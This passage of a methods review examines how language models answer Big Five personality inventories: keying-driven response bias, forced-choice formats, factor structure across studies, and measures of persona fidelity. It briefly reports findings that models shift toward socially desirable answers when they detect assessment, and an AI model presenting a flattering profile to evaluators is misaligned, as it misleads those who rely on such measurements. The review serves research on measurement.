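Among the open-weight models, larger models showed only slightly less response bias. The correlation between the magnitude of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across domains, and it wasn't statistically significant in any of them.

The proprietary models showed significantly less bias than the open-weight models on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. Across all the questionnaires and tasks that had enough items of both kinds, the mean absolute bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human respondent. The human figure understates how biased individual people are, because opposite biases cancel out in the average.

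Ten models are too few to test separately whether trait or bias dominates among them. Their forward and reverse means correlated less strongly than those of the open-weight models, but the correlation was still well outside the negative range found in people. The 81% to 90% figure therefore mostly describes open-weight models, half of which have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. It would be wrong to apply it unchanged to a leading proprietary model, though even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had clearly different profiles on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

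### High alphas from keying alone

Besides measuring personality, Meyer and colleagues used 24 questionnaires and tasks on risk-taking, such as choosing between two lotteries. In an earlier project, 1,507 people had completed them. In a lottery task, keying is the position of the risky option. A risk-seeking model will pick that option whether it is labelled A or B, while a model biased toward B will keep picking B regardless of which option is risky. Together with the five Big Five domains, these made 29 instruments, ranging from entirely forward-keyed to evenly balanced.

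The more reverse-keyed items a scale had, the less consistent the models' answers looked. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between a scale's items, compared with −0.41 in people. Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a well-measured trait. On balanced instruments, the items hardly correlated, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. The relationship held in all ten prompting conditions, which varied the context, the method of reading the answer and the order of the options.

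Suppose bias accounts for 0.5 of the variance in each answer, the trait for 0.1 and noise for 0.4. If all four items on a scale are forward-keyed, every pair shares both the trait and the bias, so each pair correlates at 0.6 and alpha is 0.86. If two of the items are reverse-keyed instead, items with opposite keying correlate at 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 after the reverse-keyed answers are flipped. Two of the six pairs then correlate at 0.6 and four at −0.4, so the average correlation is −0.07 and alpha is −0.33.

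If the trait accounts for 0.5 of the item variance and bias for 0.1, alpha is again 0.86 on the forward-keyed scale but 0.78 on the balanced scale. So a high alpha on a scale whose items are all keyed in the same direction is equally compatible with a strong trait and with almost none.

### What happens when the model plays a character

Meyer and colleagues told each model to act as a respondent but gave it no persona, while the variation in the study by Serapio-García's team came from 50 personas. The first result therefore doesn't overturn the second. If one model plays every persona with the same bias, the bias doesn't vary between respondents. The forward and reverse means will then correlate negatively and alpha can be high, however large the bias is.

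The bias would still shift every character's score on an unbalanced scale by the same amount and in the same direction. Researchers can detect this shift by comparing each score with its target, but not by checking only whether the more extraverted characters get higher scores.

### Keying in the thirty facets

The next step is an inference, since Meyer and colleagues did not score facets. On any scale, the formula implies that the ordinary score is

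score = θ + *b* × (*f* − *r*) / *n*

where *f* and *r* are the numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items and *n* is their total. A balanced scale cancels the bias, and a scale with only one kind of item takes all of it.

Johnson's published keying for the IPIP-NEO-120 is fairly balanced overall, with 65 forward-keyed and 55 reverse-keyed items, but much less balanced within facets. The last column below gives the average score of a model that answers 4 to all 120 items.

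| Forward / reverse items | Facets | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 / 0 | Anxiety, Excitement-Seeking, Cheerfulness, Imagination, Self-Efficacy | 4.0 |
| 3 / 1 | Anger, Depression, Self-Consciousness, Vulnerability, Assertiveness, Activity Level, Trust | 3.5 |
| 2 / 2 | Friendliness, Gregariousness, Artistic Interests, Emotionality, Liberalism, Altruism, Sympathy, Dutifulness, Achievement-Striving, Self-Discipline | 3.0 |
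| 1 / 3 | Immoderation, Adventurousness, Intellect, Orderliness | 2.5 |
| 0 / 4 | Morality, Cooperation, Modesty, Cautiousness | 2.0 |

Only ten facets have equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items, and nine have items keyed in only one direction. Because of the keying alone, answering 4 to every item produces what looks like a detailed personality: imaginative, cheerful, sure of its abilities and fond of thrills, but also anxious, reckless, boastful, quarrelsome and dishonest.

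A model that answers 2 to every item gets the opposite scores. It scores 4.0 on Morality, Cooperation, Modesty and Cautiousness and 2.0 on Anxiety, so it looks like an honest, careful and calm assistant. This case is more worrying because a developer would have little reason to doubt the result.

Response bias distorts domain scores less than facet scores, but it still affects them. Answering 4 to every item gives 3.50 for extraversion, 3.42 for neuroticism, 3.00 for openness, 2.92 for conscientiousness and 2.58 for agreeableness. The conscientiousness score is close to neutral only because it averages facet scores that range from 4.0 for Self-Efficacy to 2.0 for Cautiousness.

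Real biases are usually smaller than a whole point, but they still matter for facet scores. A bias of 0.4 points raises Self-Efficacy by 1.6 points on its 4-to-20 scale and lowers Cautiousness by 1.6. This creates a false difference of 3.2 points between these two facets of Conscientiousness, nearly as large as the standard deviation of Assertiveness among Americans.

Johnson left the keying uneven because he cared more about reaching an alpha of 0.70, which sometimes required items of one kind only, and because he saw little convincing evidence that response bias matters much in personality measurement. This choice is defensible for people but looks much worse when the respondents are language models. In his largest human sample, the nine facets with a single kind of item have an average alpha of 0.76 and the ten balanced ones 0.72, so keying makes little difference there.

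The IPIP-NEO-300 is probably safer. Johnson recounts that Goldberg started each ten-item facet scale with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, then relaxed the balance where items keyed in one direction matched the original facet much better. Across the five domains, the share of forward-keyed items ranges from 40% in agreeableness to 60% in extraversion, but a domain can be balanced while its facets are not, as with conscientiousness in the short form. Kajonius and Johnson provide the scoring keys for both forms in *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"*, so anyone planning a facet study can first count the items keyed in each direction.

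### Correcting a facet score

Estimating the bias separately for each facet of the short form isn't practical. Nine facets have only forward or only reverse items, and eleven more have just one item of one kind. Meyer and colleagues required at least two items of each kind before they compared forward and reverse scores, and only the ten balanced facets meet that rule.

Estimating response bias by domain creates a different problem, because the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items of a domain come from different facets. A model with no response bias might score 3 on Trust, Altruism and Sympathy and 5 on Morality, Cooperation and Modesty. Its forward mean for agreeableness would be 3.00 and its reverse mean 1.59, so the formula would give a bias of −0.71. Correcting for that would remove a real difference between facets.

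A better method is to estimate a single bias, *b*, from the ten balanced facets. Half of each facet's items are reverse-keyed, so *b* is the average of the forty unflipped answers minus 3. The researcher can then subtract *b* × (*f* − *r*) / *n* from each facet score. For the model that answers 4 to everything, *b* is 1 and all thirty corrected scores are 3.0, which is the right result because its answers contain no information.

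This correction assumes that the bias is the same across the whole inventory. The stability that Meyer and colleagues found within inventories supports the assumption, but nobody can check it on the nine facets whose items are all keyed in the same direction. The correction also fails near the ends of the scale. If a character has a true level of 5 and a bias of 0.8, its forward-keyed answers should average 5.8, but the scale stops at 5. Its reverse-keyed answers average 1.8, so the formulas return a trait of 4.6 and a bias of 0.4. This problem will be common because researchers often ask models to play extreme characters.

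Meyer and colleagues suggest another remedy, reversing the answer scale on half of the items so that 1 means "very accurate", but they have not tested it. This would cancel a preference for high numbers without requiring new items, but probably not a preference for the word "accurate".

### Answers that look good

Social desirability is another distortion, and balanced keying does not correct it. A respondent who wants to seem kind will agree with "Trust others" and disagree with "Distrust people". This raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, as real trust would, so the whole effect ends up in the trait score.

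Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models also shift their answers on Big Five inventories towards a socially desirable profile when they detect that they are being assessed. The models' scores rose on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and fell on neuroticism.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how large such a shift can be. They created 50 personas with known target scores on the five domains and described each one in adjectives, using words like "extremely" or "a bit" to mark the degree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then completed a questionnaire as each persona twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make a really good impression.

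On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted in the desirable direction on all five domains when asked to impress, about as much as people do under similar instructions. The size of the shift was measured as the average shift divided by its standard deviation across personas, so more uniform shifts score higher. An average shift of 0.6 scores 2.0 if its standard deviation is 0.3, but 1.0 if it is 0.6. The test also partly measures how well the models follow instructions. It shows how easily a rating scale can be faked, but not how much desirability affects a model's answers when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

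Desirability can also distort some facets more than others. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate items for desirability from 1 to 9. They checked the method on 100 adjectives, where each model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.95. Several of the items also appear in the IPIP-NEO-120. "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas", from Intellect, got 2.63, while "Do not like poetry", from Artistic Interests, got an almost neutral 4.63. A model biased toward desirable answers would therefore tend to deny the first item much more strongly than the second. It could then appear more intellectual than artistic without any such difference in its character. In neuroticism, "Dislike myself" (1.02), from Depression, is much less desirable than "Worry about things" (2.70), from Anxiety, so the same bias would lower Depression more than Anxiety.

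### Forced choice

In a forced-choice inventory, respondents choose which of two statements describes them better. If both are equally flattering, a wish to look good doesn't favour either. Research has found that this format reduces faking in people. Okada and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues in which forced choice was less sensitive to temperature than ratings and better at distinguishing between models.

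Okada and colleagues built theirs from 98 public-domain IPIP items. An optimisation program chose thirty pairs of statements from different domains, matching the two statements in each pair as closely as possible on desirability. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 on the nine-point scale. For example, "Accept people as they are" is paired with "Enjoy hearing new ideas", and "Cut others to pieces" with "Dislike myself". Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is).

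Simply counting choices would give every respondent the same total, since a point for one domain is a point lost for another. Nobody could then score high on everything. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a statistical model in which each statement has a hidden appeal that depends on the respondent's trait and on how strongly the statement reflects it. The answer depends on the difference in appeal:

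η = (appeal of right statement − appeal of left statement) / √2

The larger η is, the more likely the respondent is to choose a high number. Fitting the model to all the answers gives a separate estimate for each domain.

Forced choice reduced the shift between honest and flattering answers for every model, often to nearly zero, though a noticeable shift remained in some. But under honest instructions, ratings usually matched the personas' target scores more closely, although most forced-choice results still correlated with the targets at 0.50 or more. Okada and colleagues call 0.50 acceptable, but at that level the targets explain only a quarter of the variation in the scores. The comparison was somewhat unfair to forced choice, because sixty statements produce sixty ratings but only thirty comparisons.

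The way the statements are paired may be a further reason for the loss. If low neuroticism counts as desirable, every pair contains either two desirable statements or two undesirable ones. A persona with more desirable traits than another on all five domains finds both statements in a pair more fitting, or both less fitting, so the two personas may give nearly the same answers. The inventory should therefore measure the shape of a profile better than its overall level. This is an inference from the design, but it would matter here because Okada and colleagues gave their personas desirable traits that tend to go together, as they do in people.

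Forced choice doesn't remove response bias. A model may prefer the left-hand statement, just as it may prefer option B in a lottery, and the risk tasks that Meyer and colleagues used had more bias than the personality items. Each trait therefore needs both positively and negatively keyed statements, and each kind needs to appear on both the left and the right.

The inventory measures five domains, with twelve statements for each. Twelve statements for each of the thirty facets would take 360 statements in 180 pairs, more statements than the whole IPIP-NEO-300 contains. The inventory also never pairs two statements from the same domain, so it doesn't directly compare facets of the same domain, such as Trust and Modesty.

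## Testing whether the items and the trait structure fit language models

Balanced keying and forced choice correct for the way a model uses an answer scale, but they cannot fix a questionnaire that doesn't suit the respondent. A facet's items have to make sense for the respondent, and answers to them have to correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to items from other facets. Psychologists check both conditions in people before they interpret a score. Questionnaires have mostly failed these checks in language models, but the results depend heavily on what researchers treat as a respondent.

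### Items about parties and belongings

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of Big Five items that don't apply to a language model: "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around". An assistant doesn't go to parties or own anything. Such items lack content validity, the requirement that a scale's items be relevant to the trait in the intended respondents and together cover it. Judges usually rate content validity item by item.

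In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn and colleagues assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories for language models. The original items had insufficient content validity, but items adapted for models could reach a sufficient level.

An adapted item is a new item, though, so the human norms no longer apply to it. As a hypothetical example, "Leave my belongings around" could become "Leave loose ends in my answers". Judges might still accept that as a sign of low orderliness, but there would be no human norms for it.

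The problem is also worse for some facets than for others. In the IPIP-NEO-120, three of the four Gregariousness items mention parties or crowds, whereas Assertiveness, another facet of Extraversion, has items such as "Take charge" that suit a chatbot fairly well. Rewriting the inventory for language models would barely change the Assertiveness scale, but the Gregariousness scale would no longer measure the same trait.

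This objection is weaker when the model plays a character. A fictional accountant can love large parties, and the model can correctly answer an item about parties on her behalf.

*LLMs Aren't Human* lists six properties of human traits: they are internal, stable over time, consistent across situations, different between individuals, relevant to behaviour and useful as descriptions. It concludes that models do not fully meet any of them. For some properties, the evidence is thin rather than negative. On stability over time, for example, Zierahn and colleagues cite studies both for and against it.

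### A small factor analysis

Factor analysis treats each answer as the result of a few hidden traits, called factors, plus noise. In the simplest case, with all scores standardised,

*x* = λ*W* + ε

where *W* is the trait, λ is the item's loading on it and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Two items on the same factor should then correlate at λ₁λ₂. Two items on different factors should correlate at λ₁λ₂φ, where φ is the correlation between the factors.

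Suppose two items measure Assertiveness and two measure Trust, all with loadings of 0.8, and the two traits correlate at 0.2. The second column below gives the expected correlations between the items. The third gives the correlations for respondents who differ only in how much they want to look good, so that this desire drives all four answers.

| Pair of items | Two separate traits | One shared quality |
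| --- | --- | --- |
| Both from Assertiveness | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Both from Trust | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One from each (four pairs) | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Alpha of each two-item scale | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Alpha is the same in both columns because it depends only on correlations within a scale, so it cannot show that the second group's Assertiveness and Trust scores measure the same thing.

Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find groups of correlated items without proposing a structure first, and confirmatory factor analysis to measure how well a proposed structure reproduces the correlations. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the proposed structure with one in which no items are related. A perfect fit has a CFI of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

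A researcher also has to check that the factors are distinct, because a structure can fit well even when they are not. If the researcher lets φ vary, the two-factor structure fits the third column perfectly, with φ at 1.

The last check, measurement invariance, asks whether an inventory works the same way in two groups. It has several levels:

- **Configural invariance:** the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
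- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal.
- **Scalar invariance:** respondents with the same trait level also give the same average answer to each item, whichever group they belong to.

Comparing a model's average score with human norms requires scalar invariance. A response bias that is stronger in models than in people violates this invariance by shifting the models' answers at every trait level.

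### High alphas on scales that do not fit

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest thorough test of this kind in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Each model played 100 characters described in a few lines, such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily."

They first looked at which items grouped together. When people answer the BFI-2, the items form five clear groups, one per domain, and reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction to forward-keyed ones. No model's answers formed these five groups, and only GPT-4's partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

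They then ran confirmatory analyses. These figures are from the version where each character answered the whole inventory in one conversation. Fresh contexts gave the same or lower CFIs.

| Respondents | Average domain alpha | CFI, one factor per domain | CFI, three facets per domain | CFI, all five domains together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 characters | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
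| GPT-3.5 characters | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 characters | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 (different inventory) |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit for single domains. The two can easily occur together. Suppose a domain's twelve items fall into two clusters of six, with correlations of 0.9 within each cluster and 0.3 between them. Alpha is 0.94, although the items don't share a single trait. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha can't be treated as a measure of reliability unless the structure it assumes fits.

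The comparison with people counts less against language models than it first appears, because human answers also miss the 0.95 threshold. With one factor per domain, GPT-4's answers fit almost exactly as well as human answers. A hundred respondents is also very few for a sixty-item inventory, and small samples tend to make fit look worse.

The facet column needs even more caution. Adding facets improved the fit for people and worsened it for both GPT models, but this may not mean that the models' answers lack facet structure. If facets are free to correlate, the one-factor structure is the special case in which they correlate perfectly, so adding facets should hardly ever reduce the fit. A fall from 0.78 to 0.55 suggests that the analysis treated the models' facets as uncorrelated, or that the estimation went wrong.

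Another result is harder to explain away. Soto and John found that the BFI-2 fits people's answers well, or nearly so, once the analysis includes a factor for the tendency to agree. When Sühr and colleagues added that factor for language models, the calculation failed to reach a solution in every condition.

### Five domains across 244 models

The characters in that study came from prompts, whereas *Personality Without Persons?* compares the models themselves. Zierahn and colleagues chose the inventory with the best content validity and gave it to 244 models from 49 families.

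Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five domains (which the abstract calls "facets") merged into one factor, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two domains that correlate at 0.92 share 85% of their variance, so scoring them separately adds very little information.

Alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm, may be a cause. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that this training systematically moved scores towards socially desirable traits. If models differ mainly in how far the training moved them, a model that gains on one desirable trait will tend to gain on the others, which would produce the pattern in the third column of the small example. Response bias is another possible cause, since Meyer and colleagues traced most of the variation between models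 to it. Its effect here would depend on how evenly the adapted inventory balances its items.

Either way, the result is strong evidence against using Big Five scores to rank models. Models could still have a common character, because a trait they all share adds nothing to the differences between them.

### Repeated answers from one model

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated each model as a population and drew about 400 sets of answers from it. They used no personas and varied only the temperature. They used the HEXACO-60, an inventory with ten items per domain.

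GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. The confirmatory analysis of GPT-3.5 produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and the analysis of GPT-4 reached no solution. For the 365 human respondents, the model's fit was mediocre (CFI = 0.75), but the items mostly grouped as expected.

Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in these models, but their design can't really show this. If one person filled in an inventory 400 times, the small changes between attempts would reflect mood and carelessness, and nobody would expect the Big Five to emerge from them. They acknowledge that no instrument can be validated on a single individual, and that it is unclear whether a model is more like an individual or a population.

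### Invented people as respondents

Personas supply the missing variety. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) repeated the 2004 study by Ashton, Lee and Goldberg that helped establish HEXACO. In the original, 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and their answers formed six factors. In the new study, GPT-4 wrote 310 biographies, with occupations matched to the census for England and Wales, and then rated each character on a nearly identical list.

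Mercer and colleagues settled on ten factors to describe the characters' answers. Several resembled HEXACO domains, including honesty, agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Emotionality split into three factors, covering gendered traits, sentimentality and anxiety. Parts of openness also split into one factor for scholarly interests and another for artistic ones.

The choice of ten factors is not very secure. The usual plot of the variance each factor explains suggested five, but Mercer and colleagues chose ten because that solution had the highest average alpha, 0.73, of those they compared.

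Some factors in the smaller solutions had negative alphas, as low as −0.56. That is odd for adjectives chosen because they load strongly on one factor, but it would make sense if the calculation did not reverse-score adjectives with opposite loadings. Factors whose main adjectives nearly all loaded in the same direction, such as dishonesty, had alphas above 0.9, while the factor that set "messy" against "overneat" reached only 0.45. If so, the ten-factor solution may have come out best partly because of a scoring error.

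A second set of 310 characters, most of them professionals, produced eight factors, none of them for honesty. Mercer and colleagues attribute this to the biographies, in which GPT-4 had supplied mild faults such as poor time management when asked for a negative trait. The census-based characters had a wider range of faults, and dishonesty was their first factor. A small change in the instructions for writing characters therefore determined whether an honesty factor appeared.

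The biographies also produced largely similar personalities across capable models. Mercer and colleagues gave a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire to several models playing the census-based characters and compared the scores with GPT-4's adjective ratings. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 0.22 for a small Llama model.

### How much the respondents explain

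These studies use different models, inventories and methods, so they can't isolate the effect of the respondents. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, come closer by giving the same items to one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, under different conditions. They measure how closely its factors match human ones with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two lists of loadings:

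congruence = Σ λₕλₘ / √(Σ λₕ² × Σ λₘ²)

Here λₕ is an item's loading in people, and λₘ is its loading in the model's answers. Identical patterns score 1. By convention, 0.85 to 0.94 is a fair match. Comparing two random halves of the human sample gave about 0.99.

| Source of variation | IPIP items | BFI-2 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling only | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Persona prompts giving five domain levels | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
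| Domain levels supplied through trained components | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.79 to 0.80 |

Adding personas roughly doubled or tripled the match without changing the model. However, part of the structure came from the researchers, who drew the five domain levels, including the correlations between domains, from human data. The model contributed the link from those five numbers to answers on particular items.

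Using personas doesn't guarantee a human structure. Sühr and colleagues used them, and their analyses still failed. One reason may be that a line about yoga in a persona reveals little about most traits. The models' ability also matters. Serapio-García and colleagues used similar biographies with the IPIP-NEO-300 and ran an exploratory analysis with five factors. More than 72% of items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Even for GPT-4o, the extraversion factor correlated at only 0.41 with the ordinary extraversion score.

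Newer models come even closer when they answer as real people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about survey participants and had them answer a Big Five inventory as those participants. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the five expected groups of items with every kind of input, even demographic details alone. Age and occupation can't specify five separate traits in much detail, so the groups probably came largely from the model's knowledge of which items belong together.

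In the same study, no comparison between people and their simulated versions reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the models. This suggests that the models' answers follow a theory of personality more closely than people's answers do. The structure was less clear on a second inventory, but the human answers to it didn't form five clean groups either.

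The choice of respondents therefore explains much of the disagreement over whether a structure appears at all, but not the remaining mismatch in loadings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) suggests that structural failures may reflect unsuitable methods rather than missing traits. This is plausible for repeated answers from a single model. It is less convincing for the 244 models, since people also differ from each other without assigned personas, and their answers do show the five domains.

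The persona studies offer reasonable support for domain scores from capable models that play a character, if the personas vary enough. Comparing the models themselves requires the trait structure to hold across models, and so far it doesn't.

### What thirty facets would require

No published study appears to have tested the full thirty-facet structure in language models. Serapio-García and colleagues came closest with their factor analysis of the IPIP-NEO-300, which covers all thirty facets, but they extracted only five factors. Sühr and colleagues included facets in their analysis of the BFI-2, but only three per domain.

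A proper test would need personas that differ on individual facets. If a prompt says only that a character is highly extraverted, it doesn't distinguish her Friendliness from her Assertiveness. The model can fill in a difference from its own associations, but it will tend to fill in the same one for every extravert. Facets of the same domain would then correlate almost perfectly after correction for noise, and six facet scores would contain little more information than one domain score.

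Setting all thirty facets independently at random would cause the opposite problem: facets of the same domain would hardly correlate, and the domains would disappear. The best source of profiles is therefore real people, whose facets within a domain correlate without being identical. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) already uses such data, with answers from 307,313 people to all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO.

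The test would also need many more characters than most studies have used. Thirty facets form 435 pairs, of which 75 are siblings. Two sibling scales that each have an alpha of 0.75 should correlate at about 0.75 if they measure the same trait, and at about 0.64 if they measure traits whose true correlation is 0.85. With 100 characters, the 95% margin around 0.64 is about ±0.12, which is too wide to rule out a single trait. With 1,000 distinct characters, the margin is about ±0.04, which is narrow enough to rule it out.

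The researcher would then fit the thirty-facet structure and a five-domain structure to the same answers, and check whether the facets improve the fit and whether their loadings match those in people. The personas should not repeat the wording of the items, because a model could then reproduce the whole hierarchy by matching phrases, even if it could not tell Friendliness from Assertiveness.

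## Scoring how faithfully a model reproduces a facet profile

A developer who gives a model a target profile needs to know how closely the model reproduces it. Domain scores are a poor check. In the invented example below, the six extraversion targets average 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 and describe a character who is warm and takes charge but dislikes crowds and thrills. Three models complete the inventory as this character.

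| | Friendliness | Gregariousness | Assertiveness | Activity Level | Excitement-Seeking | Cheerfulness | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Model A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model C | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Model A misses the character entirely, and Model B shows the right pattern in a much weaker form. Model C reproduces every difference between the facets but scores half a point too high on every facet. Model C is the closest of the three, but it is the only one that would fail a check of the domain average.

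### Error, correlation and slope in one profile

The simplest measure is the mean facet error, the average distance between a measured score *m* and its target *t* over *n* facets:

mean facet error = (1/*n*) Σ |*m* − *t*|

It is 1.0 for Model A, 0.67 for B and 0.5 for C. Squared errors show exactly what a domain check leaves out. If *d* is a facet's distance from its own domain average, then

average (*m* − *t*)² = (domain error)² + average (*dₘ* − *dₜ*)²

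The first part is the error in the domain average and the second is the error in the pattern of facets. For Model A the sum is 0 + 1.33, and for Model C it is 0.25 + 0.

Even a model that plays the character perfectly won't have a facet error of zero, because four answers are a noisy measure. In people, the standard error of one Assertiveness score is 1.3 points on the 4-to-20 scale, or 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 5. Normally distributed noise of that size produces an average absolute error of about 0.26. A model's noise may be larger or smaller, and researchers can estimate it by repeating and rewording the prompts.

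Response bias also adds to the error. With the keying of the IPIP-NEO-120, a bias of 0.4 raises Excitement-Seeking and Cheerfulness by 0.4 and Assertiveness and Activity Level by 0.2, and does not change the other two Extraversion facets. The mean error across the six facets is then 0.2 even if the model has no other fault, so it makes sense to correct for bias before scoring fidelity.

A correlation across sibling facets tests whether the model gets the pattern right, whatever its overall level:

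*r* = Σ *dₜdₘ* / √(Σ *dₜ*² × Σ *dₘ*²)

For Model B this is 2.75 / √(8 × 1) = 0.97, which looks excellent. But a correlation ignores the size of the differences. The slope measures it:

slope = Σ *dₜdₘ* / Σ *dₜ*²

Model B's slope is 2.75 / 8 = 0.34, so its differences between facets are only about a third as large as intended. For example, Friendliness should be 2.5 points above Gregariousness but is only 1.0 above. A slope greater than 1 would mean that the model exaggerates the intended differences.

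| | Domain error | Mean facet error | Correlation | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 1.0 | undefined | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model A's correlation is undefined, unlike its slope, because its six scores don't vary and the correlation formula divides zero by zero. A study that drops undefined correlations before averaging would therefore leave out its worst failures.

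Researchers also have to compute the correlation within domains. If a model gives every facet the average target for its domain, as Model A does, the correlation across all thirty facets equals the square root of the share of target variance that lies between domains. When that share is two thirds, the correlation is 0.82, even though the model reproduces none of the differences between facets within a domain.

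*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) scores a persona's consistency as a correlation across six BFI-2 facets. Only two of them, Intellectual Curiosity and Creative Imagination, share a domain (openness), and the other four each come from a different domain. A high correlation could therefore come almost entirely from differences between domains.

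Six facets are also very few for estimating a correlation. Pooling the distances *d* from all five domains and many personas gives much steadier estimates of *r* and the slope.

### Order and size across many personas

The same two questions apply to a single facet when a model plays many personas. For Assertiveness, they are whether personas with higher targets get higher scores, and whether the differences are large enough. Spearman's rank correlation measures the first by comparing the order of the targets with the order of the scores. The second is measured with a slope, calculated as before but using distances from the average persona.

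Researchers often report only a correlation. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) reports correlations close to 1 between the scores given in the prompt and those measured by questionnaires. These correlations are for the five domains, although an appendix describes all thirty facets. The paper also plots the measured scores against the given ones, which shows that Llama-3-8B hardly reflected openness.

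*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), a study of simulated social networks, best illustrates why matching the rank order of the targets is not enough. Bin Tareaf gave each simulated user a system prompt that described the five domains in words, each at one of nine levels from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Before running the simulations, he gave each persona the IPIP-NEO-120 and compared its domain scores with their targets. He had decided in advance to accept a model if the rank correlation reached 0.60.

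Llama-3.2-3B passed easily, with 0.85 for openness and 0.96 for agreeableness. But its score moved by only 0.36 points between the lowest and highest openness targets. Bin Tareaf then added a second rule requiring the score to move by at least one point on the five-point scale.

| Model | Openness, rank correlation | Openness, points moved | Agreeableness, rank correlation | Agreeableness, points moved | Accepted |
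| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.71 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.86 | 1.32 | 0.48 | 1.21 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 1.93 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 2.22 | 0.95 | 3.06 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.97 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 2.17 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.95 | 2.31 | 0.95 | 1.84 | yes |

The rank correlations did little to distinguish the models. The comparison used nine personas but only three target levels per trait. Because of these ties, nine different scores could reach a correlation of at most 0.949, rather than 1. All four accepted models reached that maximum on both traits. Llama-3.2-3B also reached it on agreeableness, although its scores moved less than a quarter as far as those of Llama-3.1-8B.

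The movements are easier to interpret as slopes. The targets ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a span of 2.4 points on the inventory's scale, so each slope is the movement divided by 2.4. Llama-3.2-3B's slope for openness is about 0.15, while the one-point rule requires about 0.42. Llama-3.1-8B's slope for agreeableness is about 1.28, so that model exaggerates the trait. A minimum movement can't catch exaggeration, so the slope should have an upper limit as well.

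Bin Tareaf added the rule after seeing the data, which is a reasonable cause for suspicion, particularly because Llama-3.2-3B, the model it excluded, would otherwise have counted against one of the study's main findings. He discloses this and points out that he applied the rule to every model and based it only on questionnaire answers. He adds that the excluded model's simulated societies also barely responded to personality. Their average spread of opinion varied by only 0.09 across conditions, compared with 0.45 to 2.06 in the accepted models. The rule is sensible, but it would be more convincing if he had set it beforehand.

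A study could apply both thresholds to each of the thirty facets, because neither is specific to domains. The IPIP-NEO-120 answers that Bin Tareaf collected would already allow facet scores, although his prompts set no facet targets.

Finally, researchers can compare the spread of the scores with the spread of the targets:

spread ratio = standard deviation of measured scores / standard deviation of targets

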